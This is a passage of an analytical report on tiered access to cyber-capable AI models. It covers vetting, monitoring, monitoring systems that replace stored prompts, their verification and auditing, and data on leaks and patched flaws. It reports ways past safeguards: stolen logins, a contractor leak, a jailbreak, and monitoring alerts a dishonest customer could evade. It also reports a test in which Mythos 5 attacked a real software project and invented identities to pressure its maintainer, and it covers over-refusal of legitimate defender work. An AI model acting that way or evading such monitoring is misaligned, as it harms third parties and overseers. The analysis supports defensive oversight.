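Separate tests of the two safeguards would reveal part of the increase. Across all attackers, vetting now fails to stop 14.5% and monitoring would miss 33%. If those failures were independent, 4.8% of attackers would get past both, rather than 7.35%. The difference comes from a correlation of only about 0.15 between the failures. Vetting and monitoring fail independently within each group, but their failures are correlated across all attackers because the thieves are hard for both to stop.

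The next table changes one assumption at a time. In the last row, attackers who can no longer steal an account apply under their own names instead.

| Change | Attackers who succeed |
|---|---|
| None | 7.35% |
| Vetting rejects every malicious applicant | 6.0% |
| Monitoring misses 30% of thieves instead of 60% | 4.35% |
| Only 2% of attackers hold a stolen account | 2.7% |

Perfect vetting barely helps, so a developer that responded to misuse by asking honest applicants for more certificates would be working on the smallest part of the problem. Better account security helps much more, which supports the rules on hardware keys and short-lived credentials. To get back to 1.5% through monitoring alone, the developer would have to catch 98.5% of the thieves.

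How closely this resembles a real programme is unknown. Anthropic has reported attacks through stolen business accounts, but no developer publishes the share of attackers who use them. No published study appears to have measured the correlation between vetting failures and monitoring failures.

A developer can't tell from its ordinary records whether vetting and monitoring fail independently. People whom vetting rejects never reach the monitoring for that tier, and attackers who get past both aren't flagged, so the developer can't count them. To find out, it would have to send in testers whose intentions it knows, some with false applications and some with accounts borrowed from approved users, and let those who got in try to misuse the model under controlled conditions. The two groups need separate miss rates, because an average over both would depend on how many testers of each kind the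 developer hired.

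## What may replace a missing safeguard, and how is the replacement verified?

Some organisations meet every condition for a tier except one. A law firm may have honest staff, secure logins and a real use for the strongest models, but its duty of confidentiality may stop it from letting Anthropic keep its prompts for 30 days. Anthropic can turn the firm away, exempt it from the rule, or accept another safeguard in place of the stored prompts. A substitute is safe only if it does the same job as the safeguard it replaces, and the payment card industry has long had written rules for judging whether it does.

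### The test in payment security

PCI DSS is the security standard that Visa, Mastercard and other card networks impose on businesses that handle card numbers. A business with a legitimate, documented reason for not meeting one of its requirements may use a compensating control instead. The control must:

- meet the intent and rigour of the original requirement
- defend about as well against the same risk
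- go beyond what the standard already requires
- deal with any extra risk that comes from not meeting the requirement
- work from now on, since it can't make up for a past lapse

The business writes down its reason for using a substitute, the aim of the original requirement, the risk involved, how it tested the substitute and how it will maintain it. An assessor re-examines the substitute at every annual assessment.

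Suppose a shop's old till system can't encrypt the card numbers it stores. The shop might instead isolate the system from the rest of its network and let only two named employees log in, from a single machine. It couldn't offer its antivirus software as the substitute, because PCI DSS already requires it. It's easy to make the same mistake with access tiers. A bank with Red Team Access must already use phishing-resistant logins, so they shouldn't count as a substitute when it asks to skip data retention.

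NIST's identity guidelines are more lenient. An organisation may replace a standard control if it can't implement it, or if a risk assessment shows that the substitute keeps risk at a level the organisation accepts. The substitute can therefore be somewhat weaker, but the organisation must document what it did, why, how the two controls compare and what risk remains. An identity service that uses a substitute must also tell the organisations that rely on it. AI developers would do well to adopt this disclosure rule, because customers and regulators can't assess a substitution they don't know about.

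### Anthropic's earlier rule for trusted users

Anthropic once set itself a standard close to the one in PCI DSS. The October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy tied safeguards to how dangerous a model was. Anthropic could give trusted users a model with reduced safeguards, but only after demonstrating that other controls gave equivalent assurance. The policy suggested combining user vetting, secure access, monitoring, log retention and incident response.

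The stored logs therefore helped make up for the weaker filters that trusted users got. A trusted user who also asks for zero data retention (ZDR) wants to replace those logs with another safeguard, so the developer has to compare the new arrangement with the full public safeguards, not just with the logs.

Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, so the clause is better read as a useful standard than a current promise. The current rules of its cyber programme contain no such condition for the organisations they exempt from data retention.

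### Two replacements for stored prompts

Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) and OpenAI's Private Safety Processing (PSP) are both designed to detect misuse across many requests without giving the developer's staff access to the conversations. The table compares them with the retention rule Anthropic introduced in June 2026.

| Step | Retention by Anthropic | EFS, with all its options on | ZDR with PSP |
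|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the content | Anthropic, for 30 days | The customer, for 30 days | The customer |
| Who holds the encryption keys | Anthropic, though eligible customers can add their own | The customer | The customer |
| What the software analyses | Stored requests and answers | A rolling window of traffic | Related interactions |
| Who receives the flag | Anthropic | The customer, while Anthropic gets an alert without content | The customer in full, while OpenAI gets the category and severity |
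| Who can read the conversation | Approved Anthropic reviewers | The customer's staff | The customer's staff |
| Who acts on the flag | Anthropic | The customer first | The customer and OpenAI |

Suppose a thief steals a tester's login at a bank that uses EFS. The thief's requests go to Claude, and the prompts and answers then move to the bank's cloud storage. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, neither the company nor its cloud partners keep copies after that transfer. Automated software looks for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or a login that someone other than its owner seems to be using.

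If the software flags any transcripts, it creates an alert, which the bank's security team can collect from storage or feed into the system it uses for other security alerts. According to Abdullahi in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, the alert includes harm categories, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts. It contains no prompts or answers. The team looks up the transcripts, decides what happened and reports back to Anthropic.

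In its September announcement, Anthropic emphasised that flags go directly to the customer. By the November launch it was clear that Anthropic receives an alert too, though Metz reports that it can't open the related data. The two designs are therefore more alike than they first seemed.

How quickly EFS works is less clear. Metz describes "occasional 15-minute scans" of the stored data, which could mean scans that last 15 minutes or scans 15 minutes apart. The difference matters because an attacker can take over a company's cloud systems in three hours. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* noted in September that Anthropic hadn't said how long the rolling window was either. If the window were one day, an attacker could avoid detection by sending one suspicious request every two days.

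In OpenAI's design, the bank also keeps the content and investigates the alert. The main difference is that OpenAI explicitly says it can use its limited signal to decide whether to restrict an account. A customer who thinks OpenAI has made a mistake can appeal, and may choose to share the conversation as evidence. This gives honest customers a reason to show OpenAI the content when it matters most.

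Under either system, the developer's software still has to read the content, wherever it is. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out that hiding data from employees is different from hiding it from systems. OpenAI is testing a stricter approach called private inference, which Metz says would hide prompts and answers from OpenAI even during processing.

### What is available, and to whom

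Anthropic announced EFS on 1 September 2026 and opened a public beta to eligible customers on 23 November. The beta covers Anthropic's own platform, Anthropic's platform on AWS, Amazon Bedrock, and Google Cloud, with Microsoft Foundry to follow. On Bedrock and in deployments that Google manages, the cloud provider runs the monitoring and the data stays in the provider's environment. Monitoring there depends on Anthropic writing good detection software, Amazon or Google running it properly, and the customer acting on the alerts.

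Anthropic lets customers switch on EFS's customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review separately. So you can't tell who can read a company's conversations just from knowing that it uses EFS.

OpenAI previewed PSP on 19 August and planned to begin the rollout and release a technical white paper in September. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that early testers included Microsoft and Databricks, and that the system doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans. By late November, PSP was in use for GPT-6 Cyber, and OpenAI listed a missing PSP set-up as one reason a request from a ZDR project might fail.

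OpenAI's data documentation now cites the white paper and describes several arrangements for business customers, which differ in how much OpenAI can keep and read:

- By default, OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days to check for abuse, and these may contain prompts and answers.
- With ZDR, it leaves customers' content out of those logs, apart from images that its scan flags as possible child sexual abuse material.
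- With ZDR and PSP, the customer provides storage that it controls, and OpenAI's automated monitoring can analyse related requests.
- With Private Retention, OpenAI keeps encrypted content on its own infrastructure, but its staff don't review it unless the law requires them to.
- With Safety Retention, OpenAI may keep conversations that its classifiers flag, and its staff may read them.

OpenAI can make a model ineligible for ZDR for a particular customer and apply one of the last two arrangements instead. It can impose Safety Retention this way only if doing so is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risk. This power is a good backstop because it lets OpenAI see the evidence when a customer won't share it. But OpenAI promises to notify the customer in writing beforehand, so an abuser would learn of the investigation before OpenAI could collect anything.

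### Exemptions without a replacement

Customers who accepted Anthropic's temporary ZDR offer on Fable had neither data retention by Anthropic nor the safeguard meant to replace it for nearly 12 weeks, until the EFS beta opened. Under the PCI DSS conditions, this was simply an exemption, because no other safeguard looked for patterns across requests.

Anthropic could reasonably have judged the risk to be small, because the Fable models had the full public safeguards and the customers were established companies. But Anthropic had described retention as essential a few weeks earlier, and anyone who stole a login from one of those companies would have benefited from the gap in retention.

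The exemptions in the cyber programme are riskier. An organisation with an exemption for Fable or Mythos can use ZDR on all the programme's models, including a Mythos model with Red Team safeguards, which blocked none of the attacks in Anthropic's test. Anthropic doesn't say whether its temporary offer on Fable counts as an exemption. If it does, the offer was meant for the public model but also removed cross-request monitoring for some customers with the most permissive access.

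The cyber programme on Bedrock now admits only exempt organisations, but Anthropic plans to let those with EFS apply too. The customer's own staff would then review the flags, and in a small security firm the reviewer may well be the tester whose work triggered them.

### When the customer is the abuser

When a login is stolen, sending the alert to the customer probably works better than sending it to Anthropic. The bank can ask its tester whether she sent the requests, while a reviewer at Anthropic would have to guess. The bank can also end the session, reset her login and look for other damage.

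It works less well as the abuser gets closer to the people who read the alerts.

| Who misuses the access | What the customer is likely to do with an alert | What the developer has to go on |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider with a stolen login | Investigate and close the account | The customer's report |
| A dishonest tester | Investigate, unless the tester can explain it away | The customer's report, perhaps a false one |
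| A dishonest member of the security team | Nothing, or delete the evidence | An alert with no answer |
| The whole company, set up as a front | Change tactics and report a false alarm | The category of the alert |

In the last row, the alert helps the attacker, a criminal company, by showing it which transcripts the software flagged. The company can then try different wording until the alerts stop. If Anthropic had retained the conversations, a reviewer could have read them without alerting the company.

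Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access to its cyber programme, and OpenAI can act on its signal, but both would have to decide without seeing the conversation. An alert labelled "exploit development, high severity" is expected from a penetration testing firm, because the firm has Red Team Access to develop exploits. The developer needs to know whose systems the firm attacked, and that may be in the part of the conversation it can't read.

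OpenAI's rule deals better with dishonest customers because it openly combines the signal with enforcement and allows Safety Retention as a further step. Neither system replaces the full investigation a developer could do with its own logs. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, says in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that zero data retention (ZDR) moves the burden of collecting evidence to the customer rather than removing it. This suits honest customers, who often prefer to investigate their own staff, but it gives dishonest customers control of the evidence against them.

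The customer also controls the storage, so if the software scans stored conversations, a dishonest administrator might delete the incriminating ones before the next scan or withdraw the key that lets the software read them. An outsider who took over the customer's cloud account could do the same, since the logs and the stolen AI credentials may both be there.

Separate storage may make it harder to connect attacks by different customers. If three front companies each did a third of the work of attacking one hospital, a developer with all the logs could compare their activity. With EFS or PSP, the monitoring would have to share some information across customers, such as a disguised identifier for the target. Both companies want to detect coordination across accounts, but they may mean only accounts within a single organisation.

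### How strong is the proof?

Gogia thinks such systems are entirely feasible and that the hard part is verifying them. The next table lists five ways to verify a control, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Form of verification | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Applicants for Red Team Access state that they use phishing-resistant logins and run background checks | Whether the statement is true |
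| Certificate | A bank shows an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate as proof of a security programme | Whether the auditor looked closely at the control in question |
| Technical check by the developer | Anthropic's Console keeps a Red Team workspace inactive until its API keys are off | Whatever the developer's software can't observe |
| Outside audit | A PCI DSS assessor examines a compensating control every year | What happens between audits |
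| Planted cases | SecureBio tested the biology safeguards on GPT-6 Astra with requests it had classified beforehand | Attacks unlike the planted ones |

The order isn't strict. A good scheme would use both technical checks and audits, because a technical check can run all day, while a yearly audit can cover things that software can't, such as whether anyone reads the alerts.

Many of the most important conditions for Anthropic's upper tiers, such as background checks and device security, rest on attestation, the weakest form of verification. Checking employment files would be hard to automate, but Anthropic could probably check logins more directly. When an employee uses single sign-on, the company's identity system can report the login method, and Anthropic could reject any session without a reported phishing-resistant method. The company could still configure its system to send false reports,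 but that would require deliberate fraud, whereas an attestation can be wrong because nobody checked.

OpenAI uses more technical checks for GPT-6 Cyber, including the one for PSP on zero-data-retention (ZDR) projects. That check shows that the monitoring is connected, but not that it catches attacks.

When the companies announced the two monitoring systems, little outside evidence about them was available. In August, *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* found that neither company had published an independent audit of its design or the specific criteria its software would use to judge a request unsafe. The large banks that helped design EFS are demanding customers, so their approval is decent evidence that it protects their data. But they cared mainly about who could see the data, and had less reason to test whether the system would catch a dishonest customer.

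Remote attestation may reduce some of the uncertainty. A special processor measures the software that a machine has loaded and signs the result, so someone elsewhere can check that the machine is running the approved program. Despite the name, this is different from a customer's signed statement. Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that works on this infrastructure, argues in the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy* that such technology can give stronger and more auditable guarantees than a policy alone.

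Remote attestation could assure the bank that only the monitoring program can read its prompts. It could also assure Anthropic that Amazon is running the right version of that program. But an approved detector would pass this check even if it was faulty. Tetali also lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the open problems. If the developer improves its detector every week, someone has to approve each new version.

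### A plan for testing replaced retention

To claim that EFS or PSP is as good as retention, a developer would have to test everything from the first request to the closing of an account. The following plan is a proposal, and its pass marks are only examples.

| Check | Test | Example of a pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic coverage | Compare the number of requests the developer processed with the number the software scanned | 99.9%, with no product left out |
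| Detection | Run the same planted attacks through the original monitoring and the replacement | No more than five percentage points worse |
| Delay | Time the gap between a planted attack and the alert | 30 minutes for severe misuse |
| Tamper resistance | Try to delete, change or withhold stored conversations | Every attempt fails or raises an alert |
| Ignored flags | Leave planted alerts unanswered | The developer restricts access within 24 hours |
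| Shut-off on failure | Withdraw the key, fill the storage or stop the scanner | Relaxed safeguards end within an hour |
| Re-test | Repeat all of the above | Every six months, and after any major change |

Average coverage can be misleading. If a company monitors 98% of its requests but leaves out one product, an insider who knows this will use that product for an attack. The developer should therefore test every route to the model separately.

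The developer can check coverage and tampering without keeping the text of conversations. To check coverage, it can use the request counts it already keeps for billing. To detect tampering, it could compute a short fingerprint of each conversation with a secret key and keep only the fingerprint. If the customer later changed a stored prompt, its fingerprint would no longer match. If the fingerprints were computed without a key, somebody might identify a short prompt by guessing the text and comparing fingerprints.

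Three of the checks combine into a simple estimate:

share of attackers stopped = coverage × detection × response

Suppose the original monitoring covered all traffic, detected 70% of attackers, and Anthropic acted in time on every flag. It stopped 70%. The replacement uses equally good software but covers 98% of traffic, and customers act in time on 90% of alerts:

0.98 × 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.617

The software stops about 62% of attackers, so the miss rate rises from 30% to 38% even though the software is no worse. To stop 70% again, it would have to detect 79% of the attackers visible to it.

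Now suppose that 10 of every 100 attackers are the customers themselves, who never act on alerts about their own work. The replacement then stops about 56 attackers, a miss rate of 44%. The software raises alerts about 13 of the 44 who aren't stopped. Roughly half of those 13 are dishonest customers, and the rest use accounts at honest companies that ignored the alert. The developer could catch some of the 13 by restricting any account whose owner doesn't answer an alert, but it would catch fewer of the dishonest customers, because they can answer with a lie.

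If monitoring is weaker, the tier's other safeguards must catch more attackers. In the earlier example, where vetting made up for a classifier the developer had switched off, vetting could miss at most 5% of attackers if monitoring missed 30%. That limit falls to 3.4% if monitoring misses 44%. A developer that accepts weaker monitoring should therefore tighten another safeguard or give the customer a lower tier.

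### How many planted cases are enough?

No finite test can show that two systems are exactly equal, so the developer has to decide beforehand how much worse the replacement may be, then run enough cases to rule out a larger difference. Drug researchers call this a non-inferiority test and use it to show that a cheaper medicine is not meaningfully worse than an established one.

In an invented test, 200 planted attacks go through both systems.

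| | Replacement catches it | Replacement misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Original catches it | 126 | 14 |
| Original misses it | 8 | 52 |

The original catches 140 attacks, or 70%, and the replacement catches 134, or 67%. The difference is three points, which is inside the limit of five. But the result depends entirely on the 22 attacks that only one system caught, and a slightly different set of attacks could have changed that split. The standard error of the difference is

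√(14 + 8 − (14 − 8)² ÷ 200) ÷ 200 = 2.3 points

With the usual one-sided 95% limit, the replacement could be as much as 3 + 1.645 × 2.3 = 6.8 points worse, so it hasn't passed. If a test of 1,000 attacks gave the same proportions, the limit would fall to 4.7 points and the replacement would pass. Finding no difference in a test of only 20 attacks would be very weak evidence that the replacement works as well.

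The 14 attacks that only the original caught need close examination whatever the total. If they all involved several customers working together, the replacement has a specific weakness, and an attacker who found it could use it every time. The planted cases should therefore include the situations in which the two designs differ most: a dishonest administrator, a deleted log, a slow attack and a group of front companies.

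Recorded attacks are enough to compare the software, but to test the response, the developer or an auditor has to stage attacks in a real deployment. Either could arrange with a bank's chief executive to send suspicious requests targeting a dummy server from an approved account, without telling the security team. Many companies already test their staff similarly with fake phishing emails. A dishonest customer, such as a front company, would behave perfectly in any drill it knew about, so the developer must test its own reaction to such customers. For instance, it could create a fictitious customer that dismisses every alert and see how long the account stays open.

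The developer also needs the original system as a baseline to compare with the replacement. Anthropic can make this comparison now because it still retains some customers' data. If nearly everyone moved to EFS, it would gradually lose the ability to find out what the replacement does worse.

### Stating the claim as a safety case

The results would be most useful in a safety case like those OpenAI has introduced for its models, with one large claim broken into smaller ones and evidence attached to each. (Anthropic confusingly calls each EFS alert a "Safety Case" too.)

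Railway engineers already make this kind of comparative argument. Under a French principle known as GAMAB, they must show that a new transport system is at least as safe overall as a comparable existing one, but they don't need to prove that it is perfectly safe.

For EFS, the main claim might be:

*For organisations with Red Team Access to Mythos 5.2, replacing retention by Anthropic with EFS raises the share of attackers who escape monitoring by no more than five percentage points.*

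It names the tier and the model because the answer may differ elsewhere. EFS may be a fine replacement for a hospital that uses the public model to summarise notes and a poor one for a new penetration testing firm. Five smaller claims would support it:

1. The software scans all the traffic from these organisations.
2. It detects planted attacks about as well as the original did.
3. The customer or Anthropic acts on alerts before serious harm occurs.
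4. Nobody can alter the stored conversations without raising an alert.
5. Access to the relaxed model ends if the monitoring stops.

Each claim needs its own evidence from the tests, and the case should record the best reasons to doubt it. The third claim is the most vulnerable because an honest bank's drill results don't show how a front company would behave. Anthropic would need separate evidence that it restricts customers who ignore alerts or explain them away too often. Without that evidence, it could narrow the main claim to established organisations or keep human review for new ones.

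A long safety case can also hide a weakness. The developer writes it, chooses the five-point limit and has a commercial interest in passing, so someone else should try to refute the argument before the developer relies on it. The case should also include an expiry date, because a detector tested against GPT-6 Cyber may miss attacks that a later model makes possible.

### Which laws could require an audit?

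Several laws give outsiders some right to examine these systems, though mostly for other reasons.

Under the GDPR, a company that processes personal data for a customer must give the customer the information needed to show that it complies, and must allow audits. A European hospital could use this right to check who can read its prompts. Because the audit concerns data protection, the hospital would have a harder time using it to find out how many attackers the monitoring misses.

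The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act gives banks stronger rights. When a bank relies on a technology supplier for a critical or important function, the contract must give the bank and its regulators rights of access, inspection and audit. In the United States, the Bank Service Company Act lets bank regulators examine companies that perform certain services for banks. A regulator could reasonably ask whether EFS would detect a stolen login at a bank, but neither law is designed to find customers who misuse a model against third parties.

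AI laws come closer to addressing that question. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and lets the European Commission evaluate those models itself. If a developer's argument for a model's safety depended on EFS or PSP, the Commission would have good reason to ask for the evidence.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and their safeguards, but it doesn't require an independent audit. It also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer that claimed a replacement safeguard was equivalent to the missing one without testing it could violate the law. But the law defines a catastrophe as a single incident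 that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, which excludes most of the thefts and break-ins that cyber monitoring is meant to catch.

Courts can also demand evidence, and customer storage changes who they would ask for it. In a copyright case brought by the *New York Times*, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said ZDR customers were unaffected because it had never kept their data. With EFS or PSP, the logs exist, but the customer holds them. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* notes that neither company has said whether a court could obtain these logs in a suit against the developer.

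For now, a contract is probably the quickest way to get a replacement for retention properly tested. A developer could require that any replacement be tested with planted cases and audited by an outside party, and large customers could ask for the results before they agree to hold the logs. The banks that spent months negotiating who may read their prompts have enough bargaining power to ask for those results.

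## Does tiered access stop attackers without shutting out defenders?

Tiered access has to keep dangerous help away from attackers while giving it to defenders. Both programmes now have enough of a record to partly check whether they do this, although most of the figures come from the developers.

### How restricted access has leaked

On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a handful of people in a private Discord chat gained access to it without permission. According to Bloomberg's account, relayed in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), one member was a contractor for Anthropic. The group used the contractor's access to look for the model, guessing its location from leaked information about the company's past practices. They then used it regularly, though reportedly not for cyberattacks. The Next Web reports that they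 gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, so there is little doubt that they had access.

The group never went through vetting. It got in because access control failed at an outside vendor. Monitoring probably failed too, since this looks like the incident described earlier, in which contractors could reach Mythos Preview for about two weeks until an outsider tipped off Anthropic. Bloomberg published its report exactly two weeks after the launch, which fits that timeline.

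The barrier between the vendor and Anthropic seems to have held, since Tech Brew (2026) reports that Anthropic had found no evidence of any effect on its own systems. But the absence of known attacks may be due more to the group's aims than to any safeguard. VKTR reported in April that Anthropic hadn't confirmed whether the group had used the model's offensive abilities.

David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak was almost inevitable because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. That is a good argument for capping users, as Anthropic now does in its upper tiers. Lindner also claimed that China must already have the model, but gave no evidence.

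The trade in stolen logins is much larger. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports that researchers at Google and its security firm Mandiant found some criminals breaking into companies' cloud accounts and others reselling the AI access obtained this way. One resale service, Jet Night, charged about $60 a month for unlimited use. A supplier to Jet Night made more than 500,000 calls with stolen keys in under eight hours and left the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million.

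That is about 17 calls a second, so a seven-day limit on keys would have made no difference. An alert on unusual volume might have, but some thieves first test a key with requests too small to trigger one. Other thieves tricked people into handing over the token of an open session, which got them past multi-factor authentication. Jet Night eventually had several outages, probably because victims noticed the theft and simply revoked their keys.

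The Google and Mandiant cases aren't known to involve an account with relaxed safeguards. They still matter for tiered access, because vetting is supposed to make misuse riskier by attaching a real name to it. Researchers at the security company Symantec point out that attackers who use somebody else's AI access stay anonymous and avoid bans, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026). A criminal who can rent access for $60 has little reason to verify his identity through Persona unless he needs help that only a higher tier gives.

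Users may also be able to get restricted abilities from the public model, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. In June, researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak that got Fable to write proofs of concept, small programs that show a flaw is real. *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (Axios, 2026) reports that Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, had seen the findings and said they involved prompts for defensive work, not mass exploitation. Fable's safeguards failed, but perhaps only for a narrow set of requests. Anthropic had said beforehand that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, and that it tries to make them either narrow or very hard to find.

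Limits on approved users have also failed. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes joining Anthropic's original cyber programme in April. Anthropic approved him for dual-use work within days and told him ransomware was still prohibited, but Claude wrote it for him anyway. He also thought the vetting wasn't very robust.

This is one user's experience with an older model, and Anthropic has since rebuilt the programme. Anthropic says Red Team Access still blocks actions such as deploying ransomware, but its tests give little sign that the remaining blocks do much to stop other attacks. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 34 of 50 attack attempts (68%) with the Red Team safeguards, and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports a 67.6% success rate without safeguards.

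An honest user can also lose control of the model. In a cybersecurity test in July, Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve information from a simulated network. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when the model's first attempts failed, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. Anthropic said the attack didn't succeed. When Anthropic replayed the test from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0–13% for three other models. The public models' safeguards were off during the test. Vetting the testers couldn't have helped, because they weren't trying to attack anyone.

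The worst leak would be theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because a thief could run a copy without access tiers. In October, intruders got into some of Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems through another company's business software. Sabah's *Yapay zeka devi Anthropic, başka bir yapay zeka tarafından hacklendi!* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, the intruders didn't reach the weights, source code or users' messages, and the company closed the access the same day. If so, the separation between office systems and models held.

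In most of these cases the attackers bypassed the vetting instead of passing it by deception, which suggests that stricter application forms would have prevented few of the known leaks. This doesn't show that vetting works well, since a criminal who applied with good forgeries and was careful afterwards wouldn't appear in any of these reports.

### What defenders complain about

Anthropic says in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that its public safeguards block most cyber work, and that it is still trying to reduce false alarms for people who are only writing secure code.

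Helton ran into one of these false alarms before he joined the programme. He asked Claude to find interesting patterns in the new settings for git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves or shares code. The system blocked the request as a cyber violation and sent him a link to the application form. The mistake delayed him by a few days, which is tolerable if it happens once but would be much worse for someone responding to a break-in.

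Nobody has published a good measurement of how often the current tiers refuse legitimate work. Campbell and colleagues found a 12.2% refusal rate, but in models released in 2024. Anthropic's October test shows that Defense Access stops most attacks, but it doesn't measure refusals of legitimate work. All ten of its scenarios were attacks, so a tier that refused everything would have scored even better.

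OpenAI's figures suggest that admission to a lower tier hasn't always helped defenders much. Axios reported that the model Daybreak Blue gave defenders in August answered only slightly more of OpenAI's most advanced test requests than the public version did. But with Astra in September, Daybreak Blue access made a large difference, even for requests to write exploits.

For most of the year, few organisations had access. In June, Axios reported that Anthropic had admitted more than 200 companies and governments, at most about 0.2% of the hundreds of thousands that Anthropic expected to need such tools.

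Price kept other defenders out. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reports that high token costs and changing rules made it nearly impossible for small and medium-sized firms to use the best American models consistently.

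The security experts Axios interviewed also said that companies don't need the most advanced models to defend themselves. This is true for most companies. A dental practice doesn't look for unknown flaws in its booking software, but it will be safer if the software's maker finds and fixes them. Lack of access matters much more to the maker, to the volunteers who maintain code the software depends on, and to security firms.

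### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Anthropic makes the largest claim for the benefits of tiered access. Its Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and its own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that more than 33,000 of these were rated critical or high severity, and that Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

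These figures come from 33 survey responses, and the organisations didn't all classify their findings the same way. The responses cover roughly a sixth of the 200 or so partners, so multiplying the figures by five is reasonable only if the other partners were about as active. The partners that answered may well have been the ones with the most to report.

Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* puts the number of patches released by October at just over 9,300. If that count covers all the reported flaws, about 7% had a patch. The real share could be higher, because some partners may have reported the flaws they found but not the ones they fixed.

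The open-source figures are more detailed. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models find in open-source software. The table shows the count as of 2 November.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Findings that outside security firms had reviewed | 6,376 |
| Findings that those firms confirmed | 6,009 |
| Reports sent to maintainers | 5,087 |
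| Reports that maintainers had acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Flaws that maintainers had patched | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. In May they had patched 97 of 1,596, or 6%, according to figures copied to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). The share doubled in just over five months, but the number of reported flaws still unpatched rose from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500.

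Some of the reports may also be wrong. Anthropic sent 3,225 of them to maintainers without an outside review. The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the reports they reviewed, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this rate includes duplicates and real bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. In November Anthropic lowered three of its totals, mainly because many reports were duplicates.

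The most thorough outside check is Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability information and so has an interest in the subject. Among the flaws he could compare, Claude had rated 91.5% as critical or high severity, but the software's maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. At the time, Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched flaws, while its detailed ledger showed 202.

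Garrity's doubts about false alarms are less convincing. He questioned the confirmation rate because Anthropic had withdrawn more entries from the ledger than maintainers had fixed. But Anthropic also marks an entry as withdrawn when an edit gives it a new number, so withdrawals don't show how many findings were false. The number of patches is the safest measure, as Anthropic itself says.

The results were better where the organisation that found the flaws owned the code and employed people to fix it. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and patch 271 flaws in its Firefox browser by late April. Many open-source projects depend on volunteers, and Anthropic says the bottleneck is the human work of checking, reporting and patching flaws. Giving more people a model that finds flaws would add to the volunteers' backlog.

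Anthropic has offered money to shorten it. In August the company announced a fund of $35 million in Claude credits for open-source security, after giving $4 million in direct donations through Glasswing. Anthropic says the fund will favour patching, and automation that other projects can copy. Credits can pay for Claude to draft patches but not for volunteers to check them, so the direct donations may do more per dollar to ease the bottleneck.

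### How long the head start lasts

If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, defenders could still have used it to find flaws, but so could attackers. The restriction was useful only while attackers had no equivalent. They will have one by the time somebody releases a comparable open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's monitoring or classifiers.

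The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this delay in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), which compares two open models with older closed ones on two tests. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as exploiting a website or breaking a cipher, with five attempts at each. The second was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

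| Open model | Closest closed model on short tasks | Closest closed model on the network attack | Estimated cost of one network attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, 4 months older | Claude Opus 4.5, just under 7 months older | $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older | $1.19 |

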